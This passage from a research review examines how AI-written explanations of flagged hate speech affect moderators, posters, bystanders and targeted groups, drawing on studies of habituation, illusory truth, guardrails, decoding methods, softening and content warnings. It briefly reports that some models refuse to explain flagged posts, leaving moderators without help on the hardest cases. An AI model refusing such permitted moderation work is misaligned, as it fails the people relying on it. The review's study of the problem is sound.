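Madriaza and colleagues' review reports the opposite result for the Polish experiment, that exposure lowered people's intention to discriminate (d = −0.47). They may have read the scale the wrong way round, which is easy to do because a high score on a measure of social distance can mean either acceptance or rejection. Even if the effect went in the direction Soral and colleagues report, it was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 0.93.

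The wider evidence that exposure increases prejudice is also weak. Researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so Madriaza and colleagues used a method that estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. The effect on negative attitudes fell from 0.41 to −0.11, and the effect on stereotypes from 0.28 to −0.02. Leaving out one unusual study also cut the effect on attitudes to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant.

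The correction for missing studies is unreliable with fewer than ten experiments, so these figures don't prove that exposure is harmless. But Madriaza and colleagues' conclusion that exposure "leads to negative attitudes" is stronger than their data justify.

Panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, disagree too. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) surveyed 1,060 Polish adults, and 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users were more prejudiced against Muslims than people who got their news from traditional media, and considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal. However, the study measured how people got their news, not how much hate speech they saw.

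In a two-wave survey in Austria in 2023, people who saw hateful or uncivil posts more often were more likely to confront the writers, according to Barr's summary for the University of Vienna. They became less supportive of moderating rude posts, but support for moderating discriminatory posts and threats stayed high however often people saw them. This is evidence against general habituation, though people who confront hateful posters may also attract more hateful replies.

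A very small brain-scan study had a more worrying result. Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, had 15 Polish adults read hateful comments about Arabs and Muslims and another 15 read comments on other subjects. Both groups then saw stories about people in pain. In those who had read the hateful comments, a brain region involved in taking other people's perspective responded less to the pain, whether the person in the story was Polish or Arab. If larger studies confirm this, hate speech would affect more than readers' attitudes toward the group it targets. But weaker activity in a scan doesn't show that people went on to treat anyone worse.

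### Reading hate speech in order to judge it

*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a moderator's work. In 2019, 2,622 Germans and Americans each judged eight invented posts and chose what to do about them. Half answered questions about free speech and minorities before seeing the posts and half afterwards, so comparing the two groups could show whether reading the posts affected their answers.

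People who had read the posts were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that others should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. In Germany, they were also 5 points less likely to support an anti-Muslim statement. If anything, reading hate speech to judge it made people less accepting of it.

Participants also showed a sign of habituation. They rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first, yet became more willing to delete them. They may have used the first post to set their scale, or their sense of what counts as hateful may have shifted. Munzert and colleagues describe all the effects of exposure as small (d below 0.25), and eight posts are few compared with a moderator's daily workload.

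An explanation puts its reader in a similar position because it presents the claim as something to judge. This is a reason to expect less habituation from explanations than from hateful comments, although a moderator who reads thousands of explanations might still come to see subtle insults as ordinary. Reading the claim once more will make little difference to someone who regularly posts hate speech. The habituation studies provide the least evidence about members of the target group, because most tested how the majority comes to see minorities.

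### Whether repetition makes a claim seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 by having students rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed level. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

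Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts that the participants knew. In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found the same effect for false news headlines after a single earlier exposure, even when the headlines were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. Introducing a hateful claim with "the post implies" is a weaker label than that, so it may not prevent the effect either.

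If repetition makes claims more believable, a correction that repeats a myth might strengthen it, and two early findings seemed to confirm this. Skurnik and colleagues reported in 2005 that telling older adults repeatedly that a claim was false made them more likely, three days later, to remember it as true. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave people a news article that said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some versions included a correction. The correction left conservatives more convinced that the weapons had existed. Researchers called such results backfire effects, and many advised against repeating a myth at all.

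Later experiments mostly failed to find backfire effects. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. In 2020, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested the situation most like that of a reader who missed the hint, where the correction itself introduces the false claim. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, a week later, those who had read the correction believed the claim no more than people who had never heard it.

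The current advice therefore accepts that a correction may repeat the myth. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which Lewandowsky, Cook and other researchers wrote as a practical guide, recommends this order:

1. State the fact.
2. Warn that a myth is coming, and mention it once.
3. Explain why it is misleading.
4. State the fact again.

The handbook also advises against drawing attention to a myth that few people have heard.

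These results are only partly reassuring, because most explanations of hate speech aren't corrections. An explanation such as "The post implies that immigrants are criminals" reports the claim but gives no reason to reject it. The backfire experiments tested texts that labeled a claim false, usually with evidence, so they don't show that merely reporting a claim is safe.

### Why stereotypes are harder to correct than myths

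A good report can settle whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A stereotype such as "immigrants are criminals" is a vaguer claim, with no number of immigrants and no comparison group, so someone who believes it can dismiss every law-abiding immigrant as an exception. Some implied claims, such as that a group doesn't belong in a country, aren't factual, so no statistic can refute them.

A sentence meant to correct a stereotype can also convey it through its grammar. In a 2018 study by Chestnut and Markman, adults who read sentences such as "girls are as good as boys at math" tended to infer that boys have more natural ability, because the sentence makes boys the standard. Saying that girls and boys are equally good avoided the problem. The first wording resembles an explanation that criticises a post's tone but accepts its premise.

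Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, list another way to answer a stereotype, which is to point out that the trait is not unique to the group. A reply to "immigrants are criminals" might say that people commit crimes in every group. This avoids arguing over exceptions but leaves open whether immigrants commit more crime than others.

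The reader most likely to believe the claim is a bystander who missed the hint and knows little about the group. Members of the target group can weigh the claim against their own experience. Moderators' risk is in between, because they know the posts are under suspicion but may read the same few stereotypes thousands of times, far more often than participants in any of these experiments. A poster who already believes the stereotype has little more to learn from the notice, but one who repeated a coded phrase without understanding it may learn the stereotype there.

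### The case for naming the prejudice

Leaving the hateful claim out of an explanation can also cause harm. A bystander who sees only that a post "breaks our rules on hate speech" may conclude that the platform is censoring a harmless remark. A member of the target group who understood the insult can't tell whether the platform understood it too. The case of Willie Horton also suggests that a coded appeal can lose its power once enough people know what it means.

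Schirch and colleagues list 25 ways of responding to hateful content, including denouncing it and showing solidarity with its victims. They say such responses aim to support the people under attack and help onlookers recognise manipulation. But they report that few projects measure whether attitudes change. One study in their review found that different groups prefer different kinds of reply, and others found that replies sometimes made a discussion more hostile. The benefits of naming a prejudice are therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

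Some research on habituation indirectly supports this case. If people become more prejudiced because they stop noticing insults, pointing an insult out could help. Pluta and colleagues cite work in which empathy exercises made people more sensitive to hate speech again. The German participants in Munzert and colleagues' experiment also became less supportive of an anti-Muslim statement after judging hateful posts, although nobody had explained the posts to them.

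For bystanders, a clear explanation that rejects the claim is probably better than a vague notice, provided that the detector is right and the post contains prejudice to expose. It is less clear whether the explanation is better for members of the target group, who may feel recognized but also have to read the insult again.

Researchers could test how explanations that repeat hateful claims affect readers by showing people implicitly hateful posts and wrongly flagged ones. Each post would appear with no explanation, with only the name of the rule, with a model's explanation that reports the claim, or with one that reports and rebuts it. The researchers would measure mood immediately afterwards, and prejudice and belief in the claim a week later. Participants would need to include members of the targeted group, because an average across all readers could hide harm to them.

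## Writing and displaying explanations that do less harm

A platform can avoid many harmful explanations by writing fewer explanations. In the earlier example of a million posts, most flags were still wrong after a second model checked them, so most explanations would be for harmless posts.

A platform can't simply drop explanations below some confidence cut-off. Moderators need the most help with doubtful posts, where good explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points in the BIASX experiment, and many mistakes can't be caught from the model's stated confidence. The platform can let the model answer that it found nothing, for example by asking what the post implies about a group, if anything. Huang and colleagues' prompt, "It is hateful because:", doesn't allow that answer. Moderators could also judge the post first and open the explanation only when they are unsure.

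The platform can wait until a moderator has decided before sending the poster an explanation, because the Digital Services Act requires reasons only when the platform restricts a post. If moderators dismiss every wrong flag, the platform in the example needs to send at most 7,300 notices, and people who wrote harmless posts never see an accusation.

### Fixed fields or free text

Omissions are easier to spot in an explanation with separate fields than in free text. The fields cover the target group, the words that matter, the implied claim and the reason that claim is wrong.

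Readers also seem to value a consistent format. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), GPT-4o and a group of disabled people each annotated short stories for subtle ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Another 106 disabled people then rated both sets of notes, without yet knowing that one set came from disabled people. They agreed with the two sets about equally, 72.3% of the time, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the human ones. Raters liked GPT-4o's plain wording and the way its corrections matched its explanations. Some complained that the human corrections contradicted their accompanying explanations.

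The comparison put the human notes at a disadvantage. The researchers had used a language model to help merge the answers of 15 to 18 people per story, and the combined text is likely to be less consistent than text written by one model.

A form can also lead a model to fill in fields that don't apply. For example, it may name a target group for a post that has none, so each field should accept "none". The form could also include a one-sentence field for the most plausible harmless reading, which moderators are more likely to read than a second full explanation.

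### Attribution and a reason

The wording of the claim can follow a simple template:

The post implies that [claim]. This is [false or demeaning] because [reason].

A program can insert the opening words, so attribution takes almost no effort. But it may not be enough by itself. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) asked disabled people about explanations of ableist comments by GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama. One comment was the question "Does your reproductive system work properly?" Gemini wrote that the question suggests disabled people can't have sex or reproduce. A participant objected that Gemini had inferred this and that it was false. Gemini had attributed the claim to the comment, but its reading was extreme, and the participant blamed Gemini for it.

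The participants often complained that the models condemned a comment without saying what was wrong with it. One comment told someone that they wouldn't succeed in STEM (science, technology, engineering and maths) with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. GPT-4 wrote that this discourages the person and reinforces stereotypes, which could be said of almost any insult about ability. A participant gave readers grounds to reject this particular comment, writing that plenty of people with dyscalculia succeed in STEM and that the comment ignores the support that could help them. Length explains part of the difference, since GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words and the participants' averaged 35.

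The template offers "demeaning" as well as "false" because not every implied claim is a claim of fact. The model can also make a mistake in the reason it gives, so a reason that readers can easily check, such as the existence of scientists with dyscalculia, is safer than a statistic the model may have invented.

The evidence on hedging is mixed. Participants in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* disliked Llama calling comments "potentially condescending". But in Smith and colleagues' study, most participants who had a preference chose GPT-4o's notes, which often used phrases like "may reinforce stereotypes". A sensible rule is to hedge about what the writer meant, which the model can't know, and to say plainly why the claim is wrong.

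### The cost of guardrails

To give a reason, a model has to engage with the hateful claim, and safety measures can interfere with that. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested this with counterspeech. They collected 227 posts, nearly all from a white supremacist forum, and had Mistral 7B Instruct write replies with and without guardrails. The guardrails were a short prompt from Mistral's developers with instructions to avoid harmful or negative content and promote fairness and positivity. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 for cogency, which covers the number of supporting arguments and their logic.

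Cogency averaged 3.04 with the guardrails and 3.38 without them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The volunteers found both sets of responses about equally polite and suitable, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave them nearly the same safety scores, 0.989 and 0.985 out of 1. The model more often answered a post's argument without the guardrails, while with them it tended to call the post harmful and urge everyone to build a fairer society.

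A third of a point is a modest loss, and the result comes from one small, old model. Guardrails in a prompt may also work differently from safety training. Removing guardrails also has a downside, since Piot and Parapar found that Mistral's standard safety prompt more than halved its hateful replies. Bonaldi and colleagues want guardrails to be better designed rather than removed, and they want a person to be able to check and edit each reply.

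They also compared replies to the whole post with replies that focused on one part of it. Replies to the implied statement had the highest average ratings for everything except relevance, where they came second. Their average cogency rating was 3.38, compared with 3.18 for replies to the whole post. Most of these differences weren't significant, but they suggest that a system could write the bare implied statement privately, use it to work out the rebuttal, and show readers only the attributed version.

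Some models refuse the task, which is roughly why Liartis and colleagues replaced the standard Llama 3.1 8B. A refusal doesn't expose anyone to a hateful claim, but it leaves the moderator without help, possibly on the worst posts. A platform that tests explanations should therefore count refusals as failures.

### Policies and vocabularies

Explanations can include a dictionary entry for a coded term, as in Explain the Flag, or quote the platform's policy, so that readers can check them against a source outside the model.

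The policy text alone is a poor explanation. *Explainability and Hate Speech* gives the example of a post calling immigrants parasites. The general policy text for that post describes "comparisons, generalisations or unqualified behavioural statements to or about insects", and the reader has to work out which of these the post contains. The policy text would help even less if the post made an insinuation in ordinary words, so a notice that quotes the rule also needs a sentence about the post itself.

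### Checking the draft

A second model can check an explanation before anyone reads it. It needs the post too, because the explanation alone shows whether a claim is attributed but not whether the post made it. Its prompt should also explain the difference between use and mention, because doing so reduced GPT-4's errors on counterspeech.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are harmful, and the checker rejects 80 of these and 45 of the 900 good ones. The platform would then show 875 explanations, 20 of them (2.3%) harmful. For each of the 125 rejected drafts, the platform could ask for a new version or send the post to a person. A real checker might do worse because it can misread posts in the same way as the first model.

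Another approach changes the model's choice of words as it writes. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested one such method, DExperts, on the small version of GPT-2. It runs two extra models alongside the main one. The "expert" learned from non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" from toxic ones. At each step, the method adjusts the main model's probability for every possible next word:

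new probability ∝ main probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the method then rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers set α, the strength of the correction, to 1.5. If the anti-expert is four times as likely as the expert to write a word, the ratio is 0.25 and the word's weight falls to an eighth (0.25^1.5 = 0.125). This works well for slurs, but every word in a sentence like "immigrants are taking over" is ordinary, so the expert and anti-expert may nearly agree and the correction may change little.

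On openings from ordinary web text, 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API, and none did with DExperts. On ToxiGen openings, which lead towards implicit hate speech, 1.5% still scored that high with DExperts. Surana and colleagues don't report plain GPT-2's result on the ToxiGen openings, so the 1.5% can't be used to measure how much DExperts helped. It is probably also too low, because Perspective misses much implicit hate speech.

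DExperts also slowed GPT-2 about tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per output. The ToxiGen outputs took 3.2 seconds each, which the researchers attribute to harder prompts, but those outputs could also be up to 50% longer.

Like toxicity scores, this kind of correction doesn't distinguish between asserting a claim and reporting one, so it could steer the model away from words that a correct explanation needs.

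### Softening the words and hiding the target

The most detailed evidence on softening comes from a study of HateBuffer, a system by Park, Kim and colleagues, although the system changed the posts that moderators read, not explanations of them. The researchers chose 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, and assigned 80 people to four groups of 20. Most participants were young adults, and only 11 had ever moderated an online community.

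The control group saw the original comments, with the targets highlighted and the offensive words underlined. The second group saw a grey box over the target. The third group saw the target but read milder versions of the offensive words, written by GPT-4o. The fourth group started with both changes and could click to see the original words. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the box covered "women" and the softened text read "embarrassing moment".

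Participants decided whether to delete or keep each comment and rated how hateful it was from 1 to 5.

| Group | Accuracy | Recall | Hatefulness of hateful comments | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.79 | 0.62 | 3.94 | 18.1 |
| Target covered | 0.75 | 0.54 | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 0.79 | 0.71 | 3.58 | 25.2 |

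Accuracy and recall didn't differ significantly between the groups. Park and colleagues emphasise that recall was slightly higher with softened wording, and suggest that people read more carefully when they had to guess the original words. But the averages imply that the group with both changes wrongly deleted about 13% of the harmless comments, compared with 4% in the control group. One participant who read softened comments said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment. Part of the higher recall may therefore come from suspicion rather than careful reading.

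The changes didn't measurably protect people's mood. In every group, fatigue rose and the balance of positive and negative feelings fell by 8 to 11 points on a scale from −24 to 24. The differences between groups weren't significant, though 75% of those who read only softened wording said it had protected their well-being. They also spent about 44% longer on the task than the control group, so they may have avoided harsher words but spent more time with hateful comments. The group with only the target covered had the smallest changes in both mood and fatigue. With 20 people per group, that could be chance, but it deserves a larger test.

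Softened comments seemed less hateful, which is a problem if the moderator has to judge severity. A platform that removes mild posts but suspends accounts for severe ones might then give the wrong penalty. Covering the target can hide the offence completely. One participant said the comment about Korea's downfall wouldn't be hate speech if the hidden word were "criminals". In other comments, the box covered an insulting name for a group, and participants who later saw the uncovered text wanted to delete comments they had kept.

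Park and colleagues point out that appeals also become harder, because the moderator has judged a modified version of the text the poster is defending. A decision that affects someone's account should be based on the words they wrote.

A platform could leave the post unchanged and soften only the explanation, which would keep the evidence visible. The explanation still has to state the claim as strongly as the post does. If "immigrants are criminals" becomes "immigrants sometimes have trouble with the law", the post looks milder than it was, and the paraphrase sounds like a reasonable observation.

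Members of the target group may not want softer words. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, showed 23 disabled social media users several designs for displaying ableist comments. Most disliked the design in which AI rephrased the comment. They found it fake and patronising, and some saw little point in it when everyone else could still read the original. Rewriting can also remove too much. In Smith and colleagues' study, a reader objected that GPT-4o had deleted a character's Deafness from a story along with the ableism.

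### Hiding the claim until the reader clicks

Most participants in Heung and colleagues' study preferred a content warning that let them choose whether to read the comment. Some liked a warning that named the type of ableism, because they could see why the system had flagged the comment and had less reason to open it. Others wanted only a general warning, since even reading the type could upset them on a bad day. Some worried that a filter might hide a death threat, which they would need to know about.

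But most of them said a button for viewing the original was too tempting, and one estimated she would click it 80% of the time. In two studies of Instagram's blurred images, *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022) found that 80–85% of participants wanted or chose to uncover a picture, and that vulnerable users were no more likely to avoid it. PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* describes similar behaviour outside the laboratory among 261 people aged 17 to 25, and The Independent's *Trigger warnings could encourage people to keep watching offensive content* reports that almost 90% of those who saw a warning chose to look.

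Warnings don't seem to soften the experience either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) combined all the available experiments and found that warnings had no effect on how people felt about the material, but made them feel worse while they waited for it. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) found the same pattern with Instagram's warning screens.

This research covers disturbing images and other negative material, and people may find it easier to leave a sentence of explanation unopened than a blurred photograph. Still, a platform shouldn't expect hiding explanations behind a click to reduce distress. The better reason to hide them is that someone who already understood the insult can see that the platform recognised it and choose not to read it again in blunter words.

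### Human review

Human review is the best safeguard for notices, and most of the time it takes may already be budgeted. At 18 seconds per post, the usual speed of the Snapchat moderators, checking all 155,800 flags in the earlier example takes about 780 hours. Spending another 30 seconds on each of the 7,300 notices adds 61 hours, or about 8%. Moderators can then correct a wrong target or an overstated claim while they still have the post in front of them.

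Because explanations can sway readers, moderators should record their decision before they see the draft notice. Counting how often moderators edit drafts about each group also helps, since frequent corrections for one group would reveal a problem with the model.

### One comment in four versions

Smith and colleagues discuss a mild example from the dataset of *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*: "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee." Said to a disabled person, the comment implies that an everyday task is a remarkable achievement for them, but said to a flatmate who burns everything, it is a joke. A system that sees only the text therefore shouldn't explain it as ableist. The table gives four possible explanations, with invented wording, for a case where the comment appears under a blind woman's video about her morning routine and the system can see the video's title.

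| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bare implied statement | Blind people can't do everyday tasks. |
| Attributed | The comment implies that it is surprising for a blind person to make coffee. |
| Attributed, with a rebuttal | The comment implies that it is surprising for a blind person to make coffee. This is patronising because it praises an adult for an ordinary task. Many blind people cook and run a home every day. |
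| Target masked | The comment implies that it is surprising for [group hidden] to make coffee. |

The bare statement is the worst of the four because it reads as the platform's own opinion and exaggerates the comment. The comment expresses surprise that she can make coffee, but doesn't say that blind people can't.

The attributed version suits the moderator, who needs to compare the claim with the comment quickly and needs a rebuttal less. It should come with the video's title, which makes the comment patronising, and with the harmless reading, that the writer meant a sincere compliment. With the masked version, the moderator would have to guess whether the comment is patronising, because surprise at someone making coffee is reasonable if the hidden group is toddlers. The masked version might work as a first view for a blind moderator who reads many such comments, if one click shows the group.

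The poster needs the rebuttal, because someone who meant to be kind won't see what was wrong from the attributed version. The platform could add to the notice that the poster may have intended a compliment. Participants in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* wanted explanations that educate people, and feared that a condescending one could lead to more discrimination. If the platform removes the comment, the notice must also include the rule and how to appeal. For a remark this mild, a suggestion before posting may be more proportionate. Smith and colleagues point out that such a comment is hard to correct, because a version that keeps the compliment tends to keep the assumption too. A compliment about something else, such as "That coffee looks good," avoids the problem.

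The notice should be specific about the comment but probably not about the person. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. Replies seemed more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and some of the user's earlier posts, but several other kinds of tailoring made them worse. The ratings came from crowd workers, who may react differently from the person being corrected. The paper also describes a field experiment in which replies tailored to hateful posts could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. A notice that quotes someone's comment history might also feel like surveillance.

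A short label, such as "patronising comment about disability", would serve the woman who made the video better, with the full explanation behind a click. Masking the group would be pointless, since she knows whom the comment is about. If she opens the explanation, she should see the version with the rebuttal, so that the platform doesn't repeat the insult without saying what is wrong with it. She should also still be able to see the original comment, in case she wants to answer it herself.
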